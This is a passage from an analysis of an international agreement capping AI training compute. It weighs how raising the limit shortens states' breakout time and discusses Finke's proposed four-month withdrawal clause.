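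Each increase in the limit would give engineers practice but shorten breakout time. In the original example, with chips already in place, breakout time is 18.3 months under a limit of 10^24, 13.3 months under 10^25 and 8.3 months under 10^26. The parties could offset some of this reduction by tightening their control of chips before each increase, so that gathering chips would take longer than regaining skill.

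Finke would also let a party withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened it. He bases the period on the fastest construction time for a data centre, so that members could stay ahead if a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips for a run at the limit. But the clause would let any member legally start a forbidden run after four months' notice, which is far less warning than the two to three years in the September proposal. Finke would leave the clause out if every country with a realistic chance of developing frontier AI had joined.
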